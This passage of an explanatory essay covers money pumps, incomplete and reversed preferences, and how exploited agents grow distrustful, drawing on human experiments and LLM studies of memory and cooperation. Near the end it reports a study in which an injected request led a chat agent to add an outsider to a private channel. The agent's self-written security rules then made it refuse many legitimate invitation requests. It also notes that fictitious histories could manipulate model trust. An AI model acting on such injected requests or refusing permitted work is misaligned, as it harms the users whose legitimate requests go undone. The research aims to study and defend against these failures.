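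Memory can therefore remove the pressure to become coherent. An agent with a good record of its options loses nothing through the gap in its preferences, so it has no loss to learn from, and its preferences can stay incomplete indefinitely. An agent without memory between sessions keeps losing the dollar but can't retain a lesson from it. The pressure to complete their preferences would mainly affect agents that forget the options they turned down but remember, or absorb into their weights, that they lost money.

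Even then, the agent might not form a preference between A and B. Suppose software responds to the loss with a reward of −1 for both swaps. The agent becomes less likely to trade A for B or B for A−. It would tend to keep whatever it already holds, without preferring A to B or B to A. This would stop the money pump, but it would also make the agent miss some good exchanges.

Decision theorists have long studied rules that take earlier choices into account. In resolute choice, for example, the agent adopts a plan and keeps to it later. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, interprets this as cooperation between a decision maker's successive selves. An AI agent that works in separate sessions needs such cooperation between sessions, and its notes make that possible. Jaffray points out that resolute choice is harder to compute, because standard planning methods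 work backwards from the end and solve each later stage without reference to the past, which is invalid when past options matter. He proposes versions of resolute choice that prevent money pumps and remain practical to compute.

A record of past options can also mislead an agent. Suppose the travel agent turned down a seaside trip at $100 last summer, and the same trip now costs $101. The rule, if applied literally, forbids booking the trip, even though the $100 price is no longer available. If the agent also turned down a mountain trip at $100 that now costs $101, it can't book either trip. The agent should stop applying the rule to an old offer once that offer can no longer be part of a money pump. Its note has to include that condition, and agents often leave conditions out of their notes.

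### Whether the gaps close anyway

If an agent follows such a rule for long enough, its record of rejected options might settle so many choices that it acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, examines this worry with a more general rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent may pick any currently acceptable plan unless another currently acceptable plan previously beat it outright. Petersen proves that the preferences of an agent following this rule never force it into a sure loss, and that it never accepts a sure loss or gives up a sure gain merely because its preferences permit it. The proof also covers choices with uncertain results.

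Petersen then considers agents that don't foresee later offers, which is the normal situation for a shop agent. The rule for them is never to choose something worse than an option they knew they could have had. If later offers bring no new outcomes, the rule never settles a choice between outcomes the agent can't compare. If they do bring new outcomes, the rule can settle some of these choices, but not necessarily all. Suppose the travel agent can compare seaside trips with each other by price, and mountain trips likewise, but can't compare a seaside trip with a mountain trip. However many trips it sees, the rule still allows it to choose either the best seaside trip or the best mountain trip. With three such groups, at least three options would stay open.

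John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who together with David Lorell had argued that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies, objected to Petersen's result. In a comment, he argued that the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replied that one choice doesn't reveal a preference. An agent that can choose among A, B and A with an extra dollar might take B today and A with the dollar another time, which a strict preference for B wouldn't explain.

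Wentworth's objection describes fairly well what a trader would see. An agent that gave up A for B will reliably keep B when the trader offers A−, a slightly worse A. A second copy that began with B and gave it up for A will just as reliably refuse a slightly worse B. The copies appear to have different preferences, but their underlying preferences are the same, and they behave differently because their records differ. If someone wiped both records, the copies would again choose arbitrarily.

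This may also explain part of a disagreement between Bales and Thornley. Bales wants to model how AI systems behave, and he suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for that purpose. He takes Thornley to be asking whether the systems actually decide by maximising expected utility. A complete ranking may be a good enough model for predicting an agent's next trade, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what the agent would do after losing its memory. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* sides with Thornley and Petersen, and takes their work to show that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility.

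Critics have also replied that an agent with complete preferences would be simpler, because it needs no special rule. This simplicity could matter when an agent has to keep its notes short. "Book the seaside" takes up less space than a list of every trip the agent has turned down. If the agent replaced the list with such a line while tidying its notes, it would fill the gap in its preferences without being exploited into doing so.

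### One trader or many

People have long defended circular preferences by saying that the victim of a money pump would catch on after a round or two and stop dealing with the trader. The usual reply is that many traders can exploit the victim in turn. If each trader makes $3 a round and gets two rounds before the agent catches on, 50 traders make $300, as much as a single trader would make from 100 rounds with an agent that never learns.

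No trader needs to complete a full round alone. One could swap C for the agent's A, another could swap B for its C, and a third could swap A for its B, months apart, each charging $1. If the agent keeps a separate memory for each customer, each memory would record one swap that it was happy to make, and none would show that it ended up with A again and $3 less. Traders could exploit incomplete preferences in the same way, if one swaps B for the agent's A and another later swaps A− for its B.

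A shared memory can protect the agent against many traders if it records the goods the agent gave up and accepted, and not just the names of people to avoid. From such a record, the agent can work out that three swaps brought it back to A and cost $3, and refuse to start the same cycle with anyone else. A list of bad traders doesn't protect it from a new trader, or from a listed one using a new name. The agent also needs the record before it trades. If 50 copies of the agent meet 50 traders at once, they can lose $150 before any of them has written a note.

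An agent with a working shared record could keep its circular preferences and still lose little. Among ten goods, at most 40 groups of three can form a circle. If the agent recorded each circle after a single $3 round and never entered it again, three-good pumps could cost it at most $120, however many traders tried. That might be cheaper than working out a consistent ranking of everything it trades.

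## What happened when people and language models were money-pumped

Since the 1980s, economists have run money pumps on lab volunteers to see whether losing money makes their choices consistent. These experiments exploit preference reversal, in which a person chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet they turned down.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets like this one. The safer bet has a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The riskier bet has an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Their average payoffs are almost the same, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people choose the safer bet but name a higher minimum selling price for the riskier one.

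*Preference Reversal*, a review by Braga (2003), reports that 32% of responses showed this pattern when the bets were played for real, while 5% showed the opposite one. Carelessness can't easily explain so large a difference. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding as applied to economics, but the pattern persisted with real payments and their other controls.

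A trader can profit from the difference. Suppose someone chooses the safer of two bets but prices it at $3 and the riskier one at $5. The trader sells them the riskier bet for $5, swaps it for the safer bet, which they prefer, and buys the safer bet back for $3, leaving them with no bet and $2 less.

Circular preferences usually aren't the cause of these reversals. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) set a sum of money for each pair of bets and had people choose between that sum and each bet. In about half of the reversals, 620 cases, the sum fell between the person's two prices. Only 10% of these cases involved circular choices. In 66%, people priced the riskier bet above the sum but then chose the sum over the bet, so they had overpriced the bet by the standard of their own choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who have to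 name a price start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough to account for the odds.

So the weakness lies mostly in how people price bets. Someone could fix it by naming lower prices, without changing which bets they prefer.

### Three experiments with a pump

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, carried out the trades with real participants. According to Braga's description, participants chose between the bets in six pairs, priced all twelve bets, and later repeated both tasks. In one version, the experimenter put them through one round of the pump for each pair in which they had reversed; the other version had no pump. The only warning they had was that the experimenter could make any trade their answers allowed.

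| | Reversals per person, first run | Reversals per person, second run | Average price gap, first run | Average price gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pump | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Pump | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

Reversals fell by about a third with the pump and a ninth without it, and Braga concludes that exploitation made people less inconsistent. But the pumped group started with more reversals and ended at about the same level as the other group, so some of its improvement may have been a return to normal. The price gap, which is the difference between the two prices in a reversed pair and the amount the trader earns, is stronger evidence. The pumped group started with the smaller gap and still cut it by 46%, compared with 29% for the other group.

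Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, made the lesson much clearer. They showed 83 people one pair of bets at a time and immediately money-pumped anyone who reversed, repeating the same pair until the person's answers agreed. By Braga's account, 29 people reversed on the first pair and took an average of 1.7 rounds to stop. Only five of the 29 reversed on the second pair, and none on the third.

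The other 54 people allow a rough comparison. Eleven of them reversed on the second pair and so experienced the pump there, and one of the eleven reversed again on the third. The remaining 43 reached the third pair without ever losing money, and six of them reversed on it. In all, one of the 40 people who had already experienced the pump reversed on the third pair, compared with about one in seven of those who hadn't. The numbers are small, so luck could explain some of the difference. But the people who had experienced the pump had also shown that they were more prone to reversing, which makes it more impressive that only one of them reversed on the third pair.

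Nobody in this experiment played the bets, so, as Braga points out, it didn't matter which ones participants preferred. They only had to give consistent answers to keep their money.

Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2001), in *Rationality spillovers*, asked whether the correction carries over to choices that nobody exploits. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, report that it did. People who had been money-pumped also became more consistent about hypothetical lotteries whose prize was an experience such as seeing a grizzly bear, mainly by lowering their price for the riskier lottery.

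Loomes and colleagues also describe a later experiment in which Cherry and Shogren explained money pumps with made-up examples and took no one's money. The explanations produced the same effects. A clear explanation of the trick seems to have much of the effect of a loss, which suggests that an agent might learn as much from a good note about someone else's loss as from a loss of its own.

### What the participants learned

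Plott argued in 1996 that people have stable preferences but need practice to find them. In his account, newcomers to a task behave erratically. With repetition and feedback they learn how the task works, and eventually they learn to anticipate other people's behavior and act on consistent preferences. If he is right, being money-pumped helped people discover preferences they already had.

His main example came from auctions run by James Cox and David Grether, in which groups of five people repeatedly offered to sell bets. The lowest bidder sold at the second-lowest price. Among people who had chosen the safer bet, the share who priced the riskier one higher fell from 75% at the first auction to 28% at the fifth, without anyone money-pumping them.

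In *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden proposed another explanation, called shaping, in which people who aren't sure what a bet is worth move their price towards the market price, even when that price contains no information about the bet. Suppose five people ask $3, $4, $5, $7 and $9 for the riskier bet, and the market price is $4. If everyone moves halfway towards the market price, the average asking price drops from $5.60 to $4.80. Prices for the safer bet start closer together, so they move less. Reversals become rarer, although nobody has learned anything about their own preferences.

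To remove this downward pull, Loomes and colleagues ran auctions in which the middle offer set the market price. Their 175 students took part in six rounds for each bet, again without a pump. When the students were selling, the usual kind of reversal fell only from 49 cases to 42 and the opposite kind rose from 10 to 19, so the total hardly changed. When they were buying, the usual kind went from 39 to 41. The auctions did reduce another inconsistency, the students' tendency to demand more for a bet than they would pay for it. For the riskier bet, the gap shrank from £1.46 to £0.53.

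Market experience can therefore remove one inconsistency and leave another. Part of the reason may be that reversals cost so little when nobody exploits them. Braga cites the economist Glenn Harrison's estimate that inconsistent answers in one earlier experiment cost people an average of 0.64 cents per decision. Braga thinks the estimate is too low, because nobody can observe what a bet is worth to someone, but he also suspects that people don't notice the cost. The $2 that a trader takes within minutes is much easier to notice.

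Other experiments support shaping too. In *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?* (Isoni, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), people's valuations moved with the price they were led to expect. *Market experience eliminates some anomalies* (Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, 2009) found that repeated markets also create new anomalies. *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal* (Kim and Hoffman, 2015) summarises that work as showing that feedback removed the usual reversal in the early rounds and then produced a different one. If people had been discovering stable preferences, their choices should have stopped changing once they reached them.

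Plott's account also has some support. *The Market*, by List and Millimet (2004), reports considerable evidence that market experience makes people more rational. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* found that stable preferences with random errors could explain people's answers when they saw the bets played out, even for no money, but not when they only imagined the bets. That fits the idea that people learn what a bet is worth to them by watching it win and lose.

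Shaping probably can't explain the results of the pump experiments, though. The trader used each participant's own prices, so there was no market price to follow. More likely, the participants either discovered their preferences or merely learned to name a lower price for the riskier bet.

They mostly corrected the price, which is compatible with both, since the price was what they had got wrong. Loomes and colleagues add that Cherry and Shogren's participants also lowered their prices for long shots outside the pairs of bets. So they learned something more general than a single price, perhaps a better sense of what long shots are worth, or a rule of thumb such as "ask less for anything unlikely to pay".

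A further test could tell these apart. If someone now prices the riskier bet at $3.50, the experimenter could offer them a choice between the bet and $3.70, then between the bet and $3.30. Someone who had found their real valuation would take the $3.70 but keep the bet over the $3.30, while someone who had only learned to name low prices might keep the bet even when offered $3.70.

Loomes and colleagues doubt that any of this has much bearing on ordinary life, where people encounter overt money pumps mainly in confidence tricks. They think people avoid these tricks more through simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by email, than through consistent preferences.

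### How consistent language models are

*Utility Engineering* (2025) makes the strongest claim for consistency in language models, concluding that they have coherent value systems that do more than repeat biases in their training data. This seems to conflict with *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, in which no single ranking fitted the models' choices.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a ranking can predict almost every choice even when a trader can exploit the exceptions. Suppose a model choosing among ten goods follows one ranking in 44 of the 45 possible pairs, but prefers the lowest-ranked good to the highest-ranked one. The ranking predicts 98% of its choices, but the exception creates eight preference cycles, one through each of the goods in between, and a trader can exploit the model with any one of them.

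Larger models tend to be more consistent. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred what models would pay for particular features from the options they chose. The larger models' valuations mostly made economic sense, although some did not in certain situations. Smaller models often favoured an option because of its position in the list. A trader could exploit that without knowing the model's preferences about the items themselves, by always putting the one he wants to sell in the favoured position.

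Even where a model's choices make sense, the prices they imply depend on the wording. The same work found that paraphrasing a question changed those prices a lot. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of AI booking agents, varied the format for six models, such as by putting the price first, giving the client a mild personality, or having the model reason before answering. These changes affected how decisively a model chose and the dollar value it seemed to place on a feature, but not the direction of its preferences.

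People who reverse their preferences have a similar problem, because the form of the question changes the price they give. Suppose an agent values a hotel breakfast at $20 under one wording and $12 under another. A trader could sell it the breakfast for $19 using the first wording and buy it back for $13 using the second. It is uncertain whether a real agent would accept both trades, because researchers estimate such values from many separate choices, and an agent that could see the first trade might refuse the second.

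If larger models have fewer inconsistencies of this kind, they also have less to learn from a money pump. Their remaining inconsistencies may depend mostly on wording, and an agent would find those hard to describe in a note.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have money-pumped a language model with memory the way Chu and Chu money-pumped people. The AI shopkeepers come closest, but customers mainly exploited the shopkeepers' gullibility, and the companies kept changing the models and tools.

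The experiment would be cheap to run. An agent that keeps notes would choose between pairs of bets and price each bet, and the researchers would pick out the pairs where it chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. They would then copy the agent so that every condition starts from the same point. Berg and colleagues couldn't copy their subjects, which is why one of their groups began with more reversals than the other. One copy of the agent would be money-pumped over several sessions and keep its notes, and the other copies would serve as controls.

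| What happens to the control copy | What a difference from the pumped copy would show |
|---|---|
| It answers the same questions, but nobody trades with it | The change comes from more than practice |
| It goes through the pump, then loses its notes | The change depends on the notes |
| It loses the same amount in a random draw | The change comes from more than losing money |
| It reads an explanation of money pumps and loses nothing | The agent's own loss adds something to the explanation |
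| It sees randomly chosen market prices | The change comes from more than following prices |

The test afterwards should include the original pairs, new pairs, reworded versions of both, and hypothetical choices like the ones about grizzly bears. If about a third of the control copies' answers were reversals, as on Chu and Chu's first pair, and the pump reduced this to a fifth, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require roughly 140 independent trials in each condition. The trials should use different bets, because copies of one model share its quirks.

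Language models have read about money pumps, so a model might recognise the standard bets and give the textbook answer. Unfamiliar goods would make this less likely. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told models that the two were worth exactly the same but that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. Each model then chose between a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability and a sure amount of one currency. In the version with the largest loss, the sure amount was worth half as much as the lottery. A model that accepts the sure amount gives up half the value for a preference that has no basis. Offering this choice before and after the pump would show whether the agent had stopped giving up value for such a preference.

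The researchers would also need to measure how exploitable the agent remains, since it might reverse less often but lose more each time. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) offers a measure based on what someone buys at different prices. If the agent buys the bundle xₜ at prices pₜ on occasion t, and σ is a way of shuffling the bundles among the occasions, a trader can earn

Σₜ pₜ · (xₜ − x_σ(t))

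Suppose an agent buys one bottle of water on Monday at $1 and three on Tuesday at $2, spending $7. A trader who knew its habits could buy three bottles on Monday and one on Tuesday for $5, sell the agent what it wants each day for the same $7, and keep $2. The $2 measures inconsistency only if the agent's needs were the same on both days. If Tuesday was hot, the agent had a good reason to buy more. In the experiment, the researchers could hold the agent's needs fixed.

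The reworded offers would probably be the most informative part. An agent that had learned only to lower one price would stop losing money on the original bet but would lose money again when the trader described the bet differently. An agent whose preferences had become more coherent would name prices that match its choices under either description, even for bets it had never seen.

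## Whether exploited agents become suspicious of everyone

An agent may stop losing money by turning away everyone who resembles the person who cheated it, without learning whom to distrust. Once it stops dealing with these people, it gets no more evidence of what they are like. Its owner would see the losses end but might not notice the sales it missed.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove won't sit on a cold one either. Learners repeat what has gone well and avoid what has gone badly. They find out when they have overrated an option, because they try it again, but not when they have underrated one, because they stay away from it. Denrell and March argue that this biases learning from experience against risky and unfamiliar options,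 even if the learner doesn't dislike risk.

Suppose a shop agent gains $10 from each honest customer and loses $15 to each cheat. A deal is worth making if the customer is at least 60% likely to be honest, since 0.6 × $10 equals 0.4 × $15. The agent doesn't know what share of customers are honest, so it keeps a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion. It starts at Beta(2,1), which amounts to having already counted two honest customers and one cheat. After s honest deals and c cheats, its estimate of the honest share is the mean of the distribution:

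(2 + s) / (3 + s + c)

The agent deals only while it estimates that at least 60% of customers are honest. In fact 90% are, so the average deal would earn it $7.50.

The estimate starts at 0.67. If the first customer cheats, which happens 10% of the time, the estimate drops to 2/4, or 0.5, and the agent never deals again. If the first customer is honest, the agent can keep dealing after one cheat, because 3/5 is exactly 0.6, but a second cheat straight afterwards lowers the estimate to 3/6, or 0.5, and the agent stops.

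To find the total chance of lock-out, note that the estimate is at least 0.6 whenever 2s − 3c + 1 is at least zero. This score starts at 1, rises by 2 with each honest deal and falls by 3 with each cheat. If q(n) is the chance of ever being locked out from a score of n, then

q(n) = 0.9q(n + 2) + 0.1q(n − 3)

with q equal to 1 for any score below zero. The solution for a starting score of 1 is about 0.129. So roughly 13% of these agents end up refusing everyone, although nine in ten customers are honest, and over three quarters of them stop at the very first deal.

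The agent has updated its belief correctly, and each refusal makes sense if it considers only the current deal. Its mistake is to ignore what it would learn from another deal. With its estimate at 0.5, the agent expects to lose $2.50 on one more deal. But the next customer is in fact 90% likely to be honest, and an honest customer would bring the estimate back to 0.6, high enough for the agent to start accepting deals again. If the agent expects enough future customers, one more deal is worth the expected loss even on its own pessimistic beliefs.

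A lower threshold would also help. An agent that stopped only when its estimate fell below 0.3 would have to meet four cheats in a row at the start to be locked out, which happens about once in 10,000 times. But it would also keep trading for a long time in a market where only 40% of customers were honest, losing an average of $5 a deal. Denrell and March describe the same trade-off, in which slower, less precise or less reliably recalled learning reduces the bias but makes the learner persist with options that really are bad. An agent that often fails to retrieve its notes is therefore somewhat protected against lock-out, but it also falls for tricks it has seen before.

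An agent can end up too pessimistic even if it never completely stops dealing with others. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers a learner that samples an option with a true average of zero. It samples twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. On average, a first average of +1 shrinks to about +0.17 after the extra samples, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67. If the results have a standard deviation of 1, learners' final estimates average −0.14, and about 59% of learners finish below zero.

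Bayesian learners give small samples less weight, and their estimates are right on average. Denrell proves that under standard assumptions most of them still underestimate, while a minority overestimate by enough to balance this out. If a firm ran a thousand copies of a shop agent with separate memories, most could be too wary even though their average belief was accurate.

People seem to misjudge each other for the same reason. In *Why So Cynical?*, participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. They greatly underestimated how many were trustworthy, even when they were paid for accurate estimates. Participants who learned whether each stranger was trustworthy, including the ones they hadn't trusted, became less cynical than those who learned this only about the strangers they had trusted.

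A shop could give its agent similar feedback by checking later whether the receipts of refused customers were genuine. This costs less than making deals with suspected cheats, but it works only where the shop can find out the truth without making the deal.

Otherwise the agent has to take an occasional risk. *In Trust We Survive* (Chen, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) describes simple game-playing agents with a trust score and a rate of experimentation that rises when trust is unstable and never falls below a minimum. The agents returned to cooperation after the researchers had forced greedy behaviour for a long period, and persistent defectors couldn't exploit them for long. These agents were small learning programs rather than language models, but an owner could give a shop agent a similar rule, such as accepting one small order a day from someone it would otherwise refuse.

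### One belief for everyone or one for each customer

The lock-out in the example happens because the agent applies one customer's behaviour to all the others. Suppose instead that it keeps a separate Beta(2,1) belief about each customer, and that 10% of customers always cheat while the rest never do. Each cheat succeeds once. That lowers the agent's estimate for that person to 0.5, so the agent refuses them any further deals, but it never refuses an honest customer.

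If 100 such customers each want to deal ten times, an agent with separate beliefs about each customer earns $9,000 from the honest ones and loses $150 to the cheats, for a net $8,850. An agent with one shared belief averages roughly $6,500. It has about an 87% chance of continuing to deal with everyone, in which case it earns only $7,500 because the cheats return every time, and about a 13% chance of earning almost nothing.

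Separate beliefs about each customer help less if honest customers sometimes look like cheats, for example because a payment fails. If this happens in 10% of an honest customer's deals, the earlier calculation applies to each relationship separately, and the agent eventually refuses about 13% of its honest regulars. Separate beliefs don't reduce the number of wrongful refusals, but they spread them out, so the owner no longer risks losing the whole business after a short run of bad deals.

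*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) tested keeping a separate trust score for each AI agent that writes to a shared memory. Each score starts at Beta(2,1). In a simulation with 200 operations per agent, nine honest agents reached an average of 0.946, and one that wrote false entries fell to 0.048. An agent that behaved well for 100 operations before turning malicious ended at 0.249. The system blocks agents that score below 0.3, and it blocked no honest ones. Scoring customers this way would be harder for a shop, because it sees most of them only a few times and can't always tell whether a deal was honest.

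Separate beliefs have the same drawback as separate memories, since a stranger starts at 0.67 no matter what the last fifty did. An agent could avoid this by letting its starting belief about newcomers shift slowly with experience, but if the belief shifts too fast, exploitation would again make the agent suspicious of everyone.

### Longer memories and less cooperation

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) directly tested whether language models become less cooperative when they remember more. Seven open models played four games in which everyone does well by cooperating but each player has an incentive not to. In the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 200 points each if both cooperate and 100 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 300. The Trust Game is similar and also has two players. In the Public Goods Game, three players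 choose whether to pay into a shared pot. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a sum, and the one who names the lower sum gets a bonus.

Each match lasted up to 500 rounds. Liu and colleagues told the models that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, and instructed them to maximise their long-run total. They varied how many past rounds a model could see, from none to 80, and ran each setting three times.

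With no history, the models mostly defected. Seeing one or two past rounds usually made them much more cooperative, because they could then reward cooperation and respond to defection. But in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, seeing more than a few rounds reduced cooperation again. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, cooperated in 92.1% of its Prisoner's Dilemma moves when it saw two rounds, 36.2% when it saw five, and 20.6% when it saw 80. Other declines were small, such as Mistral-7B's from 37.8% to 34.8% in the Trust Game.

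In the other 10 combinations, cooperation stayed high. Results for the same model could differ widely between games. GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it could see at least one round, but its cooperation in the Trust Game fell from 92.7% with two rounds to 7.3% with 80.

Liu and colleagues suggest that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and that with a long history the model can still see both many rounds later. The model then treats defection as the pattern and keeps defecting. Each player's pessimism becomes accurate, because the other player sees the same record and defects too. This differs somewhat from the hot stove effect, in which the other party may be honest all along, but in both cases the agent stops making the moves that could restore trust.

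They also paired a model that saw two past rounds with a copy that saw 80. In the Trust Game, the copy with the shorter memory cooperated more for all five models tested. For Llama-4-Scout, the cooperation rate was 32.3% with the shorter memory and 4.2% with the longer one. A short memory helped these models to forgive, but it also made them keep cooperating with a partner that rarely cooperated in return.

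#### Whether length or content does the damage

A long history might reduce cooperation simply because models handle long inputs badly. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept the history in the Trust Game at 80 rounds but replaced all except the last few with invented rounds in which both players cooperated.

| Model | Cooperation with 80 real rounds | With 40 real rounds | With 2 real rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
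| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 31.6% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2% | 11.6% | 87.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 10.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 13.5% | 36.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 28.5% | 45.4% |

The input was equally long each time, so the recovery must come from what the history contained. The models may just have continued the pattern they saw, rather than reasoned well about the friendlier record, which was fictitious. If a fictitious record can make an agent this trusting, someone could exploit that too.

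#### Lost foresight or growing paranoia

To find out why cooperation fell, Liu and colleagues counted words in about 378,000 pieces of the models' written reasoning. They compared forward-looking terms, such as "future" and "reputation", with terms about risk and past behaviour. With 80 rounds of history, forward-looking terms made up 50% of the terms counted in the combinations where cooperation held up and 34% in the others. They conclude that cooperation fell mainly because long histories weaken the models' attention to the future, rather than because the models grow more paranoid.

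Yet their paranoia measure rises with longer histories in all five models for which they report it. The measure is defensive words, such as "betray" and "risk", as a share of all defensive and cooperative words. For GPT-OSS-20B it rose from 0.29 to 0.49 because the model used fewer cooperative words, which fell from 35.6 to 15.3 per thousand. Its defensive words also fell slightly, from 14.4 to 12.9 per thousand. In the other four models, defensive words changed by at most 7%.

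So the models didn't express more fear of betrayal, but that fear made up a larger share of what they considered. Whether this counts as paranoia depends partly on the definition. The word counts are also a rough guide to what drives a decision, since "defect" counts as defensive and "cooperate" as cooperative even when a model is only describing past moves. The practical difficulty for an owner is that an agent could become much less cooperative without its notes or reasoning sounding more hostile.

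The fine-tuning test gives some support to the foresight explanation. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 pieces of forward-looking reasoning from the Public Goods Game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation in that game then rose from 50.3% to 99.9%. Cooperation also rose in three games it had not been trained on: from 34.8% to 100% in the Trust Game, from 16.6% to 95.9% in the Traveler's Dilemma, and from 85.3% to 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

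The training examples were chosen for their style of reasoning, regardless of the final move, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned to cooperate as well as to think ahead. The model also played copies of itself, so the test doesn't show whether it would stop cooperating with a player that cheats. A model that cooperates nearly 100% of the time might just be easy to exploit.

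Removing the written reasoning often helped too. With 80 past rounds of the Trust Game visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 6.9% of the time when it had to reason first and 100% when it gave only its move. Liu and colleagues think that reasoning lets a model list past defections and justify retaliation. However, for each model they highlight the game in which reasoning did the most harm, and the other results are mixed. Without reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the Trust Game still fell from 90.6% with two rounds visible to 1.6% with 80. With 80 rounds of the Public Goods Game visible, Gemma-3-12B contributed 53% of the time when it reasoned and never when it didn't.

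These experiments differ in several ways from the situation of an exploited shop agent. The models were open, mostly much weaker than current frontier systems, and played mainly against copies of themselves. They read a complete list of moves, whereas a shop agent would read its own notes, which might omit most of the defections or exaggerate them. Each match also had the same players throughout, so the results show how a model treats a partner that has defected, but not how it treats someone new.

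### Whether suspicion reaches the innocent

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured how agents treat teammates who have done nothing wrong. Four agents have to assemble a four-part password to escape a room, and each knows only one part. An agent can pay a coin to check a teammate's part. An agent that proposes a wrong password dies, but if nobody proposes a password, the game eliminates someone at random. Three of the agents run on the model under test and carry a memory from game to game. The fourth follows a script that determines when it gives wrong answers.

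When the scripted teammate was always right, the four more capable models learned to check much less. Claude Opus 4.6 made 1.3 checks a game, compared with 4.9 when it had no memory. If the teammate failed in the first game, Opus averaged 2.1 checks in the games where the teammate was right. It trusted the teammate less after the failure, but still more than it did without memory.

The models differed in whom they checked after this failure. GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the teammate that had failed, up from 7% without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also singled out that teammate. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still aimed about a quarter of their checks at it, so they mostly checked teammates that had never made a mistake. This may have been reasonable, because agents never saw the wrong answer and had to infer who had given it.

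The timing of failures also mattered. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the culprit after two failures in consecutive games, but only 24% after two failures far apart. Chen suggests that the agents' memory turns adjacent failures into a story about an unreliable teammate. A swindler who cheats twice in a week might therefore leave more lasting suspicion than one who cheats twice in a year. In every case, trust took longer to recover than it had taken to form. However, the failures were scripted errors, and no one was trying to profit from the agents.

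Noor and Jiang (2026) studied a case closer to exploitation in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*. They tested a defence that reviews what an agent has done, writes a security rule after any episode it judges harmful, and applies the rule to later tasks. The agent managed a simulated workplace chat. In one successful attack, it added an outsider to a private channel. Afterwards it completed only 18 of 50 (36%) legitimate requests to add or invite people, compared with all 50 without that attack. In a second batch of runs, it completed 52% after the attack.

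The agent still completed every unrelated task, so it hadn't become suspicious of everything. The original kind of attack failed in all 60 further attempts. The agent's new rule often treated adding people as dangerous in itself, although the danger was in following instructions from an untrusted source. The comparison runs also included an attack, but it was of a different kind and caused none of these refusals. An agent may start refusing honest requests only after an attack that resembles them.

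One attack was enough to produce the rule, and further attacks didn't broaden it. Later honest use weakened the effect, but the rule stayed in memory. Three other models resisted the attack, so the defence had no successful attacks to learn from. But it sometimes treated legitimate, sensitive actions as harmful and wrote restrictive rules when there was no attacker. An agent can therefore become suspicious without having been exploited, and someone could also provoke this suspicion on purpose.

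Other defences learn from attacks and wrongly refuse fewer harmless requests. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that a system that had learned rules from four families of attack refused only 9.6% of a set of harmless questions written to sound dangerous. It attributes those refusals to a classifier that misreads phrases such as "kill a process". In *Membrane* (2026), each memory of a harmful request includes criteria that distinguish it from similar harmless requests. Without those criteria, wrongful refusals on a test of agents rose from 6.3% to 20.5%.

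This agrees with what Noor and Jiang found when they tried to repair their defence. Showing the defence a matching legitimate request while it wrote a rule reduced the refusals, as did testing each new rule on eight legitimate requests, but neither eliminated them. Suspicion seems to spread less when the agent records both the attack and what an honest request looks like.

### How people react to being duped

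Psychologists have studied a similar reaction in people. In *Feeling Duped* (2007), Vohs, Baumeister and Chin describe how unpleasant it feels to be taken advantage of partly because of one's own decisions. They coin the word "sugrophobia" for the fear of being a sucker. People with a strong fear examine deals sceptically, while those with little of it may not notice when they are duped. After being duped, people go over what they could have done differently, which can deepen the fear but also helps them learn useful lessons.

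Being exploited can leave people more distressed without making them more careful. *Sucker Rumination* reports an experiment in which some participants were told that they had recently been duped. Among those who felt duped, the people most inclined to blame themselves harshly were the least likely to avoid whoever had deceived them.

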